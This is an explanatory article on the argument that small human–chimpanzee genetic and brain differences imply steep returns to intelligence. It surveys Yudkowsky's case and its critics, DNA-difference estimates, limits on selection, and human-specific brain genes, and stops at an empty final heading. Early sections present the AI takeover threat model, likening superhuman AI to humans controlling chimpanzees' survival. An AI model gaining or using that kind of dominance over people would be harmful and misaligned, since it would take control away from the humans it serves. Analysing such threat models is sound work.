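# Small genetic and neural differences between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of steep returns to intelligence

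## The argument from the gap between humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. They share the great majority of their DNA with humans, and their brains have the same parts as human brains, in the same general layout. But more than eight billion humans live across six continents, while chimpanzees and bonobos live wild only in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists both species as endangered.

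Some writers on artificial intelligence, above all the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, take this contrast as evidence about minds in general. They reason that if a small biological change once produced such a large change in power, another modest improvement in a mind might do the same. This is an argument about returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra ability or power comes from a given increase in brain size, neuron number or quality of brain design. Returns are steep when a small improvement produces a large gain.

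### The family tree

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived some six to seven million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since. Biologists call any member of the human line after that split a hominin. They date such splits from fossils and from the number of genetic differences between living species, and the older dates are uncertain by a million years or more.

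| Group | Approximate dates | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Split from the shared line of humans and chimpanzees 8 to 10 million years ago | The next-closest living relatives of humans |
| Chimpanzees | Split from the human line 6 to 7 million years ago | With bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans |
| Bonobos | Split from chimpanzees 1 to 2 million years ago | As closely related to humans as chimpanzees are |
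| *Australopithecus* | Lived 4 to 2 million years ago | Hominins that walked upright, with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
| *Homo erectus* | Lived 2 million to 100,000 years ago | Larger-brained hominins that spread from Africa into Asia |
| Neanderthals | Lived 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | A large-brained side branch in Europe and western Asia |
| Anatomically modern humans | From about 300,000 years ago | People whose skeletons fall roughly within the range of living humans |

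Neanderthals and their Asian relatives, the Denisovans, are archaic humans, a loose term for extinct human groups with large brains. Anatomically modern humans have existed for only about the last twentieth of the time since the split from chimpanzees. All other hominins are extinct, so a comparison of living humans with living chimpanzees covers only the two ends of a long series.

### The four steps

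Nobody in this debate sets the argument out in quite this form, but it has four steps.

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split some six to seven million years ago, and the two species still differ little in DNA and in the basic plan of the brain.
2. Humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive.
3. A difference in the intelligence of individuals caused this.
4. Small improvements in a mind can therefore bring large gains in power, and nothing shows the curve flattening at the human level.

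The power in step 2 is ecological dominance, meaning a species' control over land, energy and the survival of other species. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes humans as somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and as controlling the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzee life, in a way that chimpanzees do not. This control does not require hostility. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of orangutans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their habitat because they want the land.

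In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). Anything that does this work counts as intelligent, whatever it is made of. Their examples include a chess program and the stock market, which predicts company prices better than almost any single trader. The definition therefore covers groups as well as individuals, while step 3 is about individuals.

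### Who makes the argument, and in what words

The most technical version comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. The report is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning whether a mind that works on building better minds gains enough from that work to keep the process going. Yudkowsky sketches a range of answers. At one end, each gain is so much harder than the last that improvement gradually stops. In the middle, machines speed up economic growth gradually. At the other end, a machine improves itself very quickly, and he cites human ancestry in support of this possibility. Evolution, he writes, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds in a footnote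 that this is "incredibly oversimplified" and refers the reader to a longer analysis. The passage does not mention chimpanzees, but uses the sequence of hominin species to argue that improvements in the brain did not become drastically harder for evolution to find.

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine learning library Keras, wrote an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky responds to it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published. Chollet had complained that his opponents treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answers that this is "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee", and elsewhere describes the chimpanzee as "a smaller brain running the previous generation of software".

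In most of the reply, Yudkowsky uses the comparison to test other people's arguments. For example, Chollet holds that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky asks why this would not also prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Any argument that implies this must be wrong somewhere, because humans are much smarter than chimpanzees. Used this way, the comparison shows that a large gap in ability above an existing mind is possible. Step 4 goes further, because it is about how much improvement such a gap requires and whether more such gaps lie above humans. Yudkowsky also touches on this when he responds to Chollet's remarks on the slow pace of science by asking why anyone should think humans are nearer the upper limit of scientific ability than chimpanzees were.

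The 2025 book opens with the same theme. According to the supplement, chapter 1 is titled "Humanity's Special Power" and answers, among other questions, whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get. The fullest statement of the comparison is on another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Yudkowsky and Soares write there that human and chimpanzee brains both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra engineering module that explains the Moon landings. They grant that there are some differences in wiring and that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. Otherwise, they see the main difference as size, by a factor of three or four, so that humans run "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". They write that although the brain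 changed gradually, a "giant qualitative gap" opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They conclude that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

### Three readings of the gap

That last passage contains at least three different ideas about the gap, and writers on both sides often slide from one to another.

On the smooth-curve reading, ability rises continuously and steeply with the size and quality of the brain. A brain somewhat better than a chimpanzee's would be a good deal more capable, and the present gap is the sum of many such steps rather than the result of a single change. Yudkowsky leans this way when he tells Chollet that returns to brain size increased over the last few million years of hominin history. People with no interest in AI can hold this reading too. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a study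 whose researchers reject "silver bullet" theories, in which one new ability, such as social reasoning or tool use, set humans apart. They attribute the difference to a general expansion in how much information humans can handle, in language and problem-solving as well as social life. A smooth curve need not be steep, though, and whether greater mental capacity brings greater power is a separate question.

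A threshold is a point past which a small further change starts a process that could not run before. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way, and the reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below. Yudkowsky's 2013 report gives the numbers for the first man-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in small stages, and after each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last stage it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, although *k* had only reached 1.0006. Yudkowsky used the reactor to introduce the question of self-improving machines and said he was not arguing by analogy.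 The supplement applies the same picture to human evolution, where the contrast with chimpanzees "looks like evidence that there's at least one threshold effect in play".

Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what process may have started in the human case. In the supplement, they suggest communication, the grasp of abstract concepts, some factor that nobody has thought of, or a mixture in which every ingredient had to be good enough. A prominent candidate among anthropologists is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. On another page of the supplement, *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the naked eye, "some kind of dam broke". They support this by pointing to the absence of half-successes: chimpanzees do not write bad scientific papers, and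 nobody has found signs that *Homo erectus* tried to build nuclear reactors and did it poorly.

Critics of the argument also use the threshold reading, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, says that symbolic language and cumulative technological innovation separate humans from chimpanzees, and calls the resulting gap in understanding and technology "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". If he is right, a mind slightly better than a human one would not have the advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, unless there were another threshold just above the human level.

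The remaining interpretation is that humans gained a core of general intelligence, a compact set of mental abilities that works on almost any kind of problem, including problems it did not evolve for. The entry *general intelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, describes a bee born able to build hives and a beaver born able to build dams. A human looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam reinforced with a honeycomb. The entry supposes, for the sake of argument, that some set of factors that human brains have and chimpanzee brains lack adds up to a "central cognitive capability" for learning new fields.

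Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case on the supplement's page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet their descendants fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Beth takes longer to plan a trip but can drive anywhere, avoid traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. A core would consist of thinking like Beth's. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that generality comes in degrees and that no mature formal theory of it exists, so the core is for now a hypothesis about what underlies the wide range of human skills.

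A core may have developed slowly in the hominin line, or appeared suddenly once its parts were ready, which would make it a threshold as well. The three readings lead to different expectations. A smooth curve suggests that hominins with middling brains had middling abilities. A threshold could have produced long periods with few visible advances, followed by rapid change without a comparable change in the brain. If there is a core, living people should outperform living apes on many unrelated tasks at once, including tasks new to both species.

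### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Genetics and anatomy bear on step 1. Geneticists can count the differences between the two genomes and look for those that alter the growing brain. Anatomists can compare brain size and the number of neurons, or nerve cells, in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain most closely tied to flexible thought. Counting genetic differences is not enough to establish whether the gap is small in the sense the argument needs, because a few changes in DNA can have large effects on a body. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. In his reply to Chollet, he writes that humans share 95 percent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, and that the species presumably differ by "whole complex adaptations".

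Hardly anyone disputes that humans are dominant today, so the useful evidence for step 2 is about when they became dominant. Archaeology and ecology can show when people began to spread, drive other animals extinct and transform landscapes. If individual intelligence was enough for dominance, humans should have become dominant soon after the modern brain appeared, and a long delay would need explaining.

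Step 3 draws evidence from the most fields. Psychologists give apes and children the same tasks. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes the largest centre for this work, at the Max Planck Institute in Germany. The centre can recruit from a database of more than 20,000 children, as well as from chimpanzees and the other great apes. The article also reports an account, which it calls speculative, that small bands of hunter-gatherers first became able to cooperate, and that this set off the changes that led to language and culture. Anthropologists study how knowledge builds up in groups, and fossils and artefacts show what other large-brained hominins did with their brains.

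The dispute over this step is whether the gap lies in the single brain or in what a population of brains can store and pass on. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said in a written debate with Yudkowsky that he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked at the specifics and came to think that a sharp cultural shift was part of the cause. Chollet goes further and places most human intelligence in civilization, outside the individual brain. He cites reports of children who grew up without human company and never acquired language. Yudkowsky replies that evolution lets a species rely on whatever its surroundings always supply. For example, human vision does not develop properly without light in childhood, but nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the environment. He also does not see why the word "individual" matters in Chollet's account, since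 a hundred agents acting coherently have the same practical effect as one.

Step 4 rests partly on evolutionary reasoning about what the growth of hominin brains implies about the value of each addition, and partly on evidence about minds better than the ordinary human one. Chollet looks for such minds among people with exceptionally high IQs. He argues that if intelligence conferred power in proportion, these people would have exceptional control over their circumstances, and that they do not. Yudkowsky objects that people vary too little for the comparison to show much. A complex mental ability needs many genes working together. If it needs ten, and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand has the full set (1/2^10 = 1/1,024), which is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal within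 a species, and even Einstein had much the same mental equipment as everyone else. On this view, the range from an average person to a genius is weak evidence of what a brain of a different design, or a hundred times the size, could do.

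## How much human and chimpanzee DNA differs

Published estimates of how much human and chimpanzee DNA differs range from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. The estimates vary mostly because studies use different rules for counting differences, and to a small extent because sequencing has improved.

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and a human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about three billion of them. Geneticists compare two genomes by lining up stretches inherited from the same ancestral stretch and looking for mismatches. Sometimes one letter has changed into another, and sometimes a stretch exists in only one species because a copying error inserted it in one lineage or deleted it from the other. Other stretches, many of them long repeats, have changed so much that software cannot pair their letters.

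### One sequence counted three ways

The table shows 40 invented letters of human DNA above their chimpanzee counterpart. The dashes mark a gap.

| Species | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | ACGTTGCATCAG | GATTC | TTACGGCTAAGCT | CACACACACA |
| Chimpanzee | ACGTTGCGTCAG | ----- | TTACGGCTAAGCT | GGTTAGGGTT |

Stretches 1 and 3 contain 25 paired letters, and one of them (the eighth) differs, so the difference is 1/25, or 4 percent. Counting the five inserted letters as well raises it to 6/30, or 20 percent. Also counting the ten letters of stretch 4, where the repeats do not match, raises it to 16/40, or 40 percent.

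The measured difference also depends on how one counts insertions. A single copying error can add five letters or five thousand, so a geneticist counting the mutations that separate two species will count each insertion once.

### From proteins to complete genomes

The 1 percent figure predates genome sequencing. King and Wilson (1975), in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees*, combined several indirect measurements, and Memorial University's *Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012) works through the arithmetic. Genes specify the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. In 13 proteins with known sequences, 19 of 2,633 amino acids (0.7 percent) differed. King and Wilson also used results for 44 proteins drawn through a gel by an electric field, which separates versions with different charges. On average, the human and chimpanzee versions had about an even chance of being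 indistinguishable. For DNA itself, they relied on experiments that paired human strands with chimpanzee strands and heated them. Mismatched strands separate at a lower temperature, and the size of the drop implied that about 1.1 percent of the letters differed.

King and Wilson thought the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees was too small to explain their differences in anatomy and way of life. They proposed that the important mutations were mostly regulatory, meaning that they change when, where and how strongly a gene is active without changing the protein it makes.

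Thirty years later, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, aligned 2.4 billion letters of DNA from a captive-born male chimpanzee with the human genome and found that 1.23 percent of the paired letters differed. Some of those positions also vary among humans or among chimpanzees, so the consortium put the fixed difference between the species at 1.06 percent or less. It counted about 35 million single-letter changes. Insertions and deletions were rarer, at about five million, but covered more DNA, about 90 million letters or 3 percent of each genome. Adding the single-letter differences to the insertions and deletions gives the figure of about 4 percent that Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, prefer to the familiar 1 percent.

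The consortium also compared 13,454 pairs of genes and found that 29 percent of them make identical proteins in both species. *Eighty percent of proteins are different between humans and chimpanzees* puts the identical share at about a fifth. Either way, most human proteins differ from the chimpanzee version, but the differences are usually small. A protein counts as different if a single amino acid has changed, and the typical protein in the consortium's list differed by two, one in each lineage. Proteins in King and Wilson's sample averaged about 290 amino acids, so two changes would leave a protein of that length more than 99 percent the same.

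The two lineages have also gained and lost whole genes. Science (2007) reported a study by Matthew Hahn and colleagues that found a 6.4 percent difference in the number of gene copies. Asked in the same article whether all these differences could be combined into one percentage, the geneticist Svante Pääbo, a member of the consortium, said, "I don't think there's any way to calculate a number."

The highest figures come from Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. They sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end, including the repetitive regions that earlier projects had left out. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align with another species' genome or did not pair with it one-to-one. For humans and chimpanzees, the total difference is 13.3 to 14.9 percent, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee*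 (2025). Yoo and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to DNA that has diverged and partly to difficulty aligning repeats, so the figure overstates the biological difference by an unknown amount.

Biologists disagree about how to interpret the 15 percent figure. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), calls the 98 percent similarity figure wrong and the 15 percent difference "not trivial", since duplicated genes can take on new roles and inserted DNA can change how genes are regulated. The Panda's Thumb, replying to creationists who had seized on the new figure, defends 1.2 percent as the right measure of evolutionary distance because it comes closest to counting mutations. It adds that, when gaps are counted, chimpanzees differ among themselves by 8.8 percent and gorillas by up to 13.8 percent. Because the gap-counting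 method can put two gorillas about as far apart as a human and a chimpanzee, it is a poor guide to what separates species. Coyne agrees that both methods produce the same ape family tree.

The lower figure is more useful for the argument about intelligence, which is about how much evolution had to change. An error that copies ten thousand existing letters to a new place may have important effects, but it adds very little new design.

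### Other pairs of species

The human-chimpanzee distance is unremarkable beside other pairs. The table uses single-letter differences only.

| Pair | Letters that differ |
|---|---|
| Two people | About 0.1% |
| Chimpanzee and bonobo | About 0.4% |
| Human and chimpanzee | 1.2 to 1.3% |
| House mouse and Algerian mouse | About 1.3% |
| Human and gorilla | 1.6% |
| Human and orangutan | 3.1% |

The gorilla and orangutan figures come from a 2018 study that The Panda's Thumb cites. The figure for two people, about three million letters, comes from Khan's *I wanna be like you*. Prüfer and colleagues reported the bonobo figure in 2012 with the first bonobo genome. The mouse figure comes from Keane and colleagues (2011), who sequenced 17 strains of laboratory mouse. One strain was from the Algerian mouse, a separate species from around the western Mediterranean, and differed from the standard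 laboratory strain at about 35 million letters. Humans and chimpanzees differ at almost exactly the same number of letters, in a slightly larger genome, and the two mice live in much the same way.

The gorilla line split off before humans and chimpanzees separated, so chimpanzee DNA is closer to human DNA than to gorilla DNA, and humans and chimpanzees differ from gorillas by about the same amount. If DNA distance predicted ability, chimpanzees' abilities should be more like those of humans than those of gorillas, but they are clearly more like those of gorillas.

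Genetic distance is a poor predictor of how different two species are because most of it doesn't affect how the animals work. A mutation that makes no difference to survival can still spread through a population by luck over many generations. The consortium concluded that most human-chimpanzee differences arose through this process, called genetic drift. Such changes accumulate at a fairly steady rate in every lineage, so the total mainly reflects how much time has passed and how fast the animals breed. Mice breed within months of birth, so two mouse species could drift as far apart in roughly two million years as humans and chimpanzees did in six.

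### How many changes could matter

A rough calculation shows how many of the 35 million letter changes could have helped to make humans different. Each step needs an assumption.

The two lines have had the same time to change, so we can assume that half the changes, 17.5 million, happened on the human side. We can also assume that about a tenth of the genome is under selection, meaning that a change there can affect survival or reproduction. Many estimates of this share fall between 5 and 15 percent, and The Panda's Thumb cites a book by the biochemist Laurence Moran, who holds that 90 percent of the genome is junk. A tenth of 17.5 million is 1.75 million. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), a post on Moran's blog Sandwalk, starts from 44 million differences, which would give 2.2 million.

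This calculation assumes that changes are spread evenly across the genome, but fewer survive in functional DNA because selection removes many of the harmful ones. Science News' *Chimps to People* reports that as many as three million of the differing letters lie in genes and other functional DNA, which would put about 1.5 million on the human side. Applying the same two steps to insertions and deletions would add about 250,000 events.

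A reasonable ceiling on the letter changes is 1.5 million, and the number of useful ones must be far smaller. The consortium estimated that selection eliminates at least 77 percent of mutations that alter a protein, and that most of the rest are neutral or slightly harmful. In a typical protein, only one amino acid has changed on the human line, which makes roughly 20,000 changes across all human genes. Many of the useful changes will have affected the skin, the gut, the skeleton or the immune system. Nobody knows how many affected the brain.

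### Worden's speed limit and MacKay's answer

Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) estimates how much new design natural selection could have added to the human brain since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. It measures design in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all offspring fail to breed because of their genes, the population gains at most about one bit in that generation. Apes have few offspring, and many die for reasons unrelated to their genes or intelligence. Worden therefore assumed that the brain could gain only a fraction of a bit per generation, and concluded that the human brain contains at most about five kilobytes of genetic design that the chimpanzee brain lacks.

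Five kilobytes is 40,000 bits, or about two or three pages of plain text. Six million years is 300,000 generations of 20 years each, so the limit is roughly one bit every seven or eight generations. Worden thought five kilobytes was too little to build a specialized organ for learning language, unless that organ relied heavily on mental abilities that primates already had.

The physicist David MacKay put the ceiling on how much information selection can add much higher for species that reproduce sexually. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), he agrees that a species that reproduces without sex gains no more than about one bit per generation. If two animals in such a species have different good mutations, their descendants compete, and one mutation is lost unless it arises again in the winning line. With sex, a child can inherit both. Siblings then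 differ at many places in the genome, and when the better half of them survive, selection improves many of those places at once. In MacKay's model, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of sites under selection, and is on the order of 10,000 bits for a hundred million sites.

MacKay's model makes assumptions that favor fast selection. Every site adds to fitness independently, the population starts with plenty of variation, and selection removes exactly the worse half of each generation. No ape population has met these conditions. But Worden's conclusion fails even if MacKay's rate is a thousand times too high. A changed letter can hold at most two bits, since there are four possible letters, so the 1.5 million changes in functional DNA could hold at most three million bits, or about 375 kilobytes. Ten bits per generation would have been enough to produce all of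 it. If sex lets selection reach even that rate, the number of changed letters sets the tighter limit, and those 375 kilobytes cover the whole body. Worden's figure of five kilobytes may still be near the truth for the brain, but his argument does not establish it.

Either limit makes it unlikely that humans evolved large amounts of new mental machinery from scratch. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of the human brain as a larger, slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. It is also compatible with a core of general intelligence, as long as that core is compact or made mostly of older parts.

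Neither limit determines how large an effect a change can have. Nearly everyone with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, has the same single-letter change in one gene, which is enough to shorten the arms and legs. The regulatory mutations King and Wilson had in mind can have equally large effects, because one mutation can alter the activity of many genes while the embryo grows. Brain size could plausibly change this way. Two extra rounds of division among the cells that produce neurons would give four times as many of those cells if nothing else changed, and a small change in timing might be enough to cause the extra rounds.

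This affects what "small" means in step 1 of the argument. If a few regulatory changes tripled the size of the brain, the genetic change was tiny, but the resulting mind ran on three times as much tissue. The relevant increase for returns to intelligence is the one in the brain, which the number of altered DNA letters doesn't measure.

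## Which human-specific DNA changes altered the brain

Most of the human DNA changes that biologists have tied to the brain act before birth, on the cells that produce cortical neurons. A small change in these cells can have a large effect because of how the cortex grows.

### How the cortex grows

The cortex begins as a sheet of stem cells. At first each one divides into two stem cells, so every round doubles their number. They then become radial glia, stem cells that mostly divide into two different types of cell. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, one daughter cell usually remains a stem cell while the other becomes a basal progenitor, which can divide further before its descendants become neurons. The deep layers of the cortex form first and the upper layers last.

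Suppose three rounds of doubling turn one stem cell into eight. Each of the eight then divides unevenly five times, producing five basal progenitors, and each progenitor splits into two neurons. That makes 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 neurons. One extra round of doubling, by either the stem cells or the progenitors, would double the output.

| Extra rounds of division | Stem cells | Basal progenitors | Neurons |
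|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| One among the stem cells | 16 | 80 | 160 |
| One among the basal progenitors | 8 | 80 | 160 |
| One at each stage | 16 | 160 | 320 |

Mutations that act at different stages can therefore multiply each other's effects. Extra basal progenitors also change the mix of neurons, because these cells produce much of their output late, when the upper layers are forming. According to *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator*, about 90 percent of basal progenitors in mice belong to a type that divides little. In primates, half of basal progenitors are basal radial glia, which divide many times.

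Biologists can rarely get tissue from fetal chimpanzees, so they grow organoids, clumps of brain tissue a few millimetres across that develop from stem cells in a dish. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* reports that human and chimpanzee organoids are "remarkably similar" in their cell types, layout and gene activity. One of the few differences was that the human stem cells spent longer in the middle stages of each division. This fits the view that the two brains develop by the same plan but differ in how long cells divide and how many neurons they produce.

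### Three duplicated genes

When a copying error duplicates a gene, the original can keep doing its job while the spare copy changes. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (Song, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports about 100 such duplications in humans. Only about ten of the new genes are known to be active, present in every human genome examined so far, and free of common mutations that would shorten their proteins. Several of these affect the brain.

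*ARHGAP11B* appeared about five million years ago, when an error copied part of a gene called *ARHGAP11A*. At first the copy had no known effect on brain growth. Later a single DNA letter changed from C to G, and only this altered version makes basal progenitors multiply. *The Gliocentric Brain* notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the gene.

In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) put ARHGAP11B into ferret embryos. Ferrets suit the purpose better than mice because their cortex has folds and already contains many basal radial glia. Dividing cells became three times as common in the zone where basal progenitors live, and five times as common in its outer part. Five days after birth, when neuron production in ferrets is ending, the share of cells copying their DNA was four times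 higher among the treated cells than among the controls. A fifth of these cells in the treated animals became neurons of the kind common in the upper layers, and none did in the controls. The treated cortex grew thicker and wider.

Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, put ARHGAP11B into chimpanzee organoids. Within two days, the share of basal progenitors among the descendants of the treated cells had doubled, a rise of about ten percentage points. Blocking the gene's action in human organoids cut the number of dividing basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. The researchers call the gene necessary and sufficient for the high human level of basal progenitors, but organoids this small cannot show how the gene would affect the size of a whole brain.

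The ferret and chimpanzee experiments also controlled the gene with a strong artificial switch that is always on, which may exaggerate its effect. Two other experiments, which Fischer and colleagues summarize, activated the gene at more natural levels. In marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene produced a larger and more folded fetal cortex with more upper-layer neurons. The researchers examined fetuses, so they could not test behaviour. In mice, the enlargement lasted into adulthood, and the animals did better on tests of memory flexibility, meaning how readily they update what they have learned.

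The dates limit how much *ARHGAP11B* can explain. *Australopithecus* lived a million years or more after the duplication, yet its brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Either the crucial DNA letter changed long after the duplication, or the gene had little effect on brain size until other mutations occurred.

The second example is a small family of genes called *NOTCH2NL*, which are partial copies of *NOTCH2*. The parent gene makes a receptor that helps keep stem cells from turning into neurons too early. According to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, other primates have similar stretches of DNA, but only humans seem to make NOTCH2NL protein in the developing brain. Fiddes and colleagues, who described the family in 2018, estimated that a repair made a broken copy functional three to four million years ago, shortly before hominin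 brains began to grow markedly.

The *NOTCH2NL* protein strengthens the signal that keeps stem cells from turning into other cells. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that extra *NOTCH2NL* in mouse embryos or human organoids prolonged the phase in which stem cells copy themselves, while removing it made them turn into neurons sooner and reduced the total number of neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome that contains the *NOTCH2NL* genes tend to have small heads, and those with an extra copy tend to have large ones. That stretch also contains other genes, so the differences in head size cannot be attributed to *NOTCH2NL* alone.

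Genes of this kind can also act together. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested two neighbouring human-specific genes in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. *NOTCH2NLB* enlarged the pool of stem cells, and *NBPF14* caused more of their daughter cells to become basal radial glia. Together, the genes increased the number of basal progenitors without depleting the stem cells. This result resembles the last row of the table above.

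*SRGAP2C* affects the connections between neurons. It arose two to three million years ago as a partial copy of a gene that helps dendritic spines mature. Spines are the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory signals. The copy interferes with the parent gene, so spines mature more slowly and end up more densely packed. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2021 that mice with *SRGAP2C* had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that in monkeys carrying the gene, synapses (the contacts between neurons) matured more slowly. The monkeys also had more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and better hand flexibility. The behavioral gains were in touch and movement, and neither experiment shows that the animals could solve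 a wider range of problems.

### Human accelerated regions

Some stretches of DNA that do not code for proteins are enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene, often only in one tissue and at one stage of growth. To find enhancers that matter for human evolution, geneticists look for human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that barely changed across other mammals for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in the human line.

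Early searches found 3,171 human accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human lineage. More recent searches, which Song and colleagues review, found 312 or 1,674, depending on which species the researchers compared and how they defined fast change. The regions average about 260 DNA letters, and 96 percent lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. They cluster near genes that build the nervous system.

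The best-studied example is HARE5, an enhancer about 1,200 letters long. Since humans and chimpanzees split, it has gained ten letter changes in the human line and six in the chimpanzee line, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. It controls *FZD8*, a gene in a signalling pathway that makes stem cells divide. In 2015 a team at Duke University gave mice extra copies of the mouse *Fzd8* gene, driven by either the human or the chimpanzee enhancer. The mice with the human version had brains 12 percent larger than those with the chimpanzee version, according to Rood's *Bigger Brains*. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the experiment did not control where in the genome the added DNA landed, which can change how active a gene is.

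The Duke team later edited the human sequence directly into the mouse genome, which removes that problem. Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, found that these mice had a larger cortex, with more excitatory neurons (which activate other neurons) and regions that worked more independently of one another. Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* describes the enlargement as slight. The stem cells first copied themselves more and then produced more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human sequence's stronger effect to just four of its letter changes. ZME Science reported that tests of whether the mice were smarter were still under way.

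HAR1984 is another case like HARE5. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, swapped the human and chimpanzee versions of this region. Chimpanzee organoids with the human version had more progenitors and neurons, and human organoids with the chimpanzee version had fewer. Mice with the human version grew a thicker cortex with folds in places, although a mouse cortex is normally smooth.

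*An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) reports that mice lacking a third region, the enhancer HAR123, had trouble when the rules of a task changed. This links the region to flexible behaviour, but because mice and humans share the enhancer, deleting it tests its older function, not the effect of the human-specific changes.

### FOXP2

*FOXP2* became famous as the "language gene" because people with only one working copy struggle to learn the rapid mouth movements of speech and have trouble producing and understanding language. Only three of the protein's 715 amino acids differ between humans and mice, and two of those changed in the human line after the split from chimpanzees. Neanderthals had both changes, so the changes probably arose more than 600,000 years ago.

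Geneticists have put the two human changes to the *FOXP2* gene into mice. The paper *FOXP2* describes a comparison of almost 300 measurements across the body, in which the only significant difference was that the altered mice explored less. Closer study found less dopamine and longer neuron branches in the striatum, a brain region involved in habits and practised movements. Connections there also weakened more readily with use, which is one way a brain adjusts what it has learned. The animals' ultrasonic calls changed too. Schreiweis and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice with both changes turned a newly learned maze route into a habit sooner. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2* (2023) tested the two changes separately and found that one accounted for the whole effect on connections in the striatum.

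This evidence about *FOXP2* concerns learned movement, which is part of speech. *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation* found that mice with the mutation behind the human speech disorder are also slow to learn rapid movements, so the gene probably had a role in learning movements long before anyone spoke. The disorder, which is caused by a broken copy of the gene, shows that speech needs a working *FOXP2*, but not that the two human changes to the gene created speech.

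### Slow-maturing neurons

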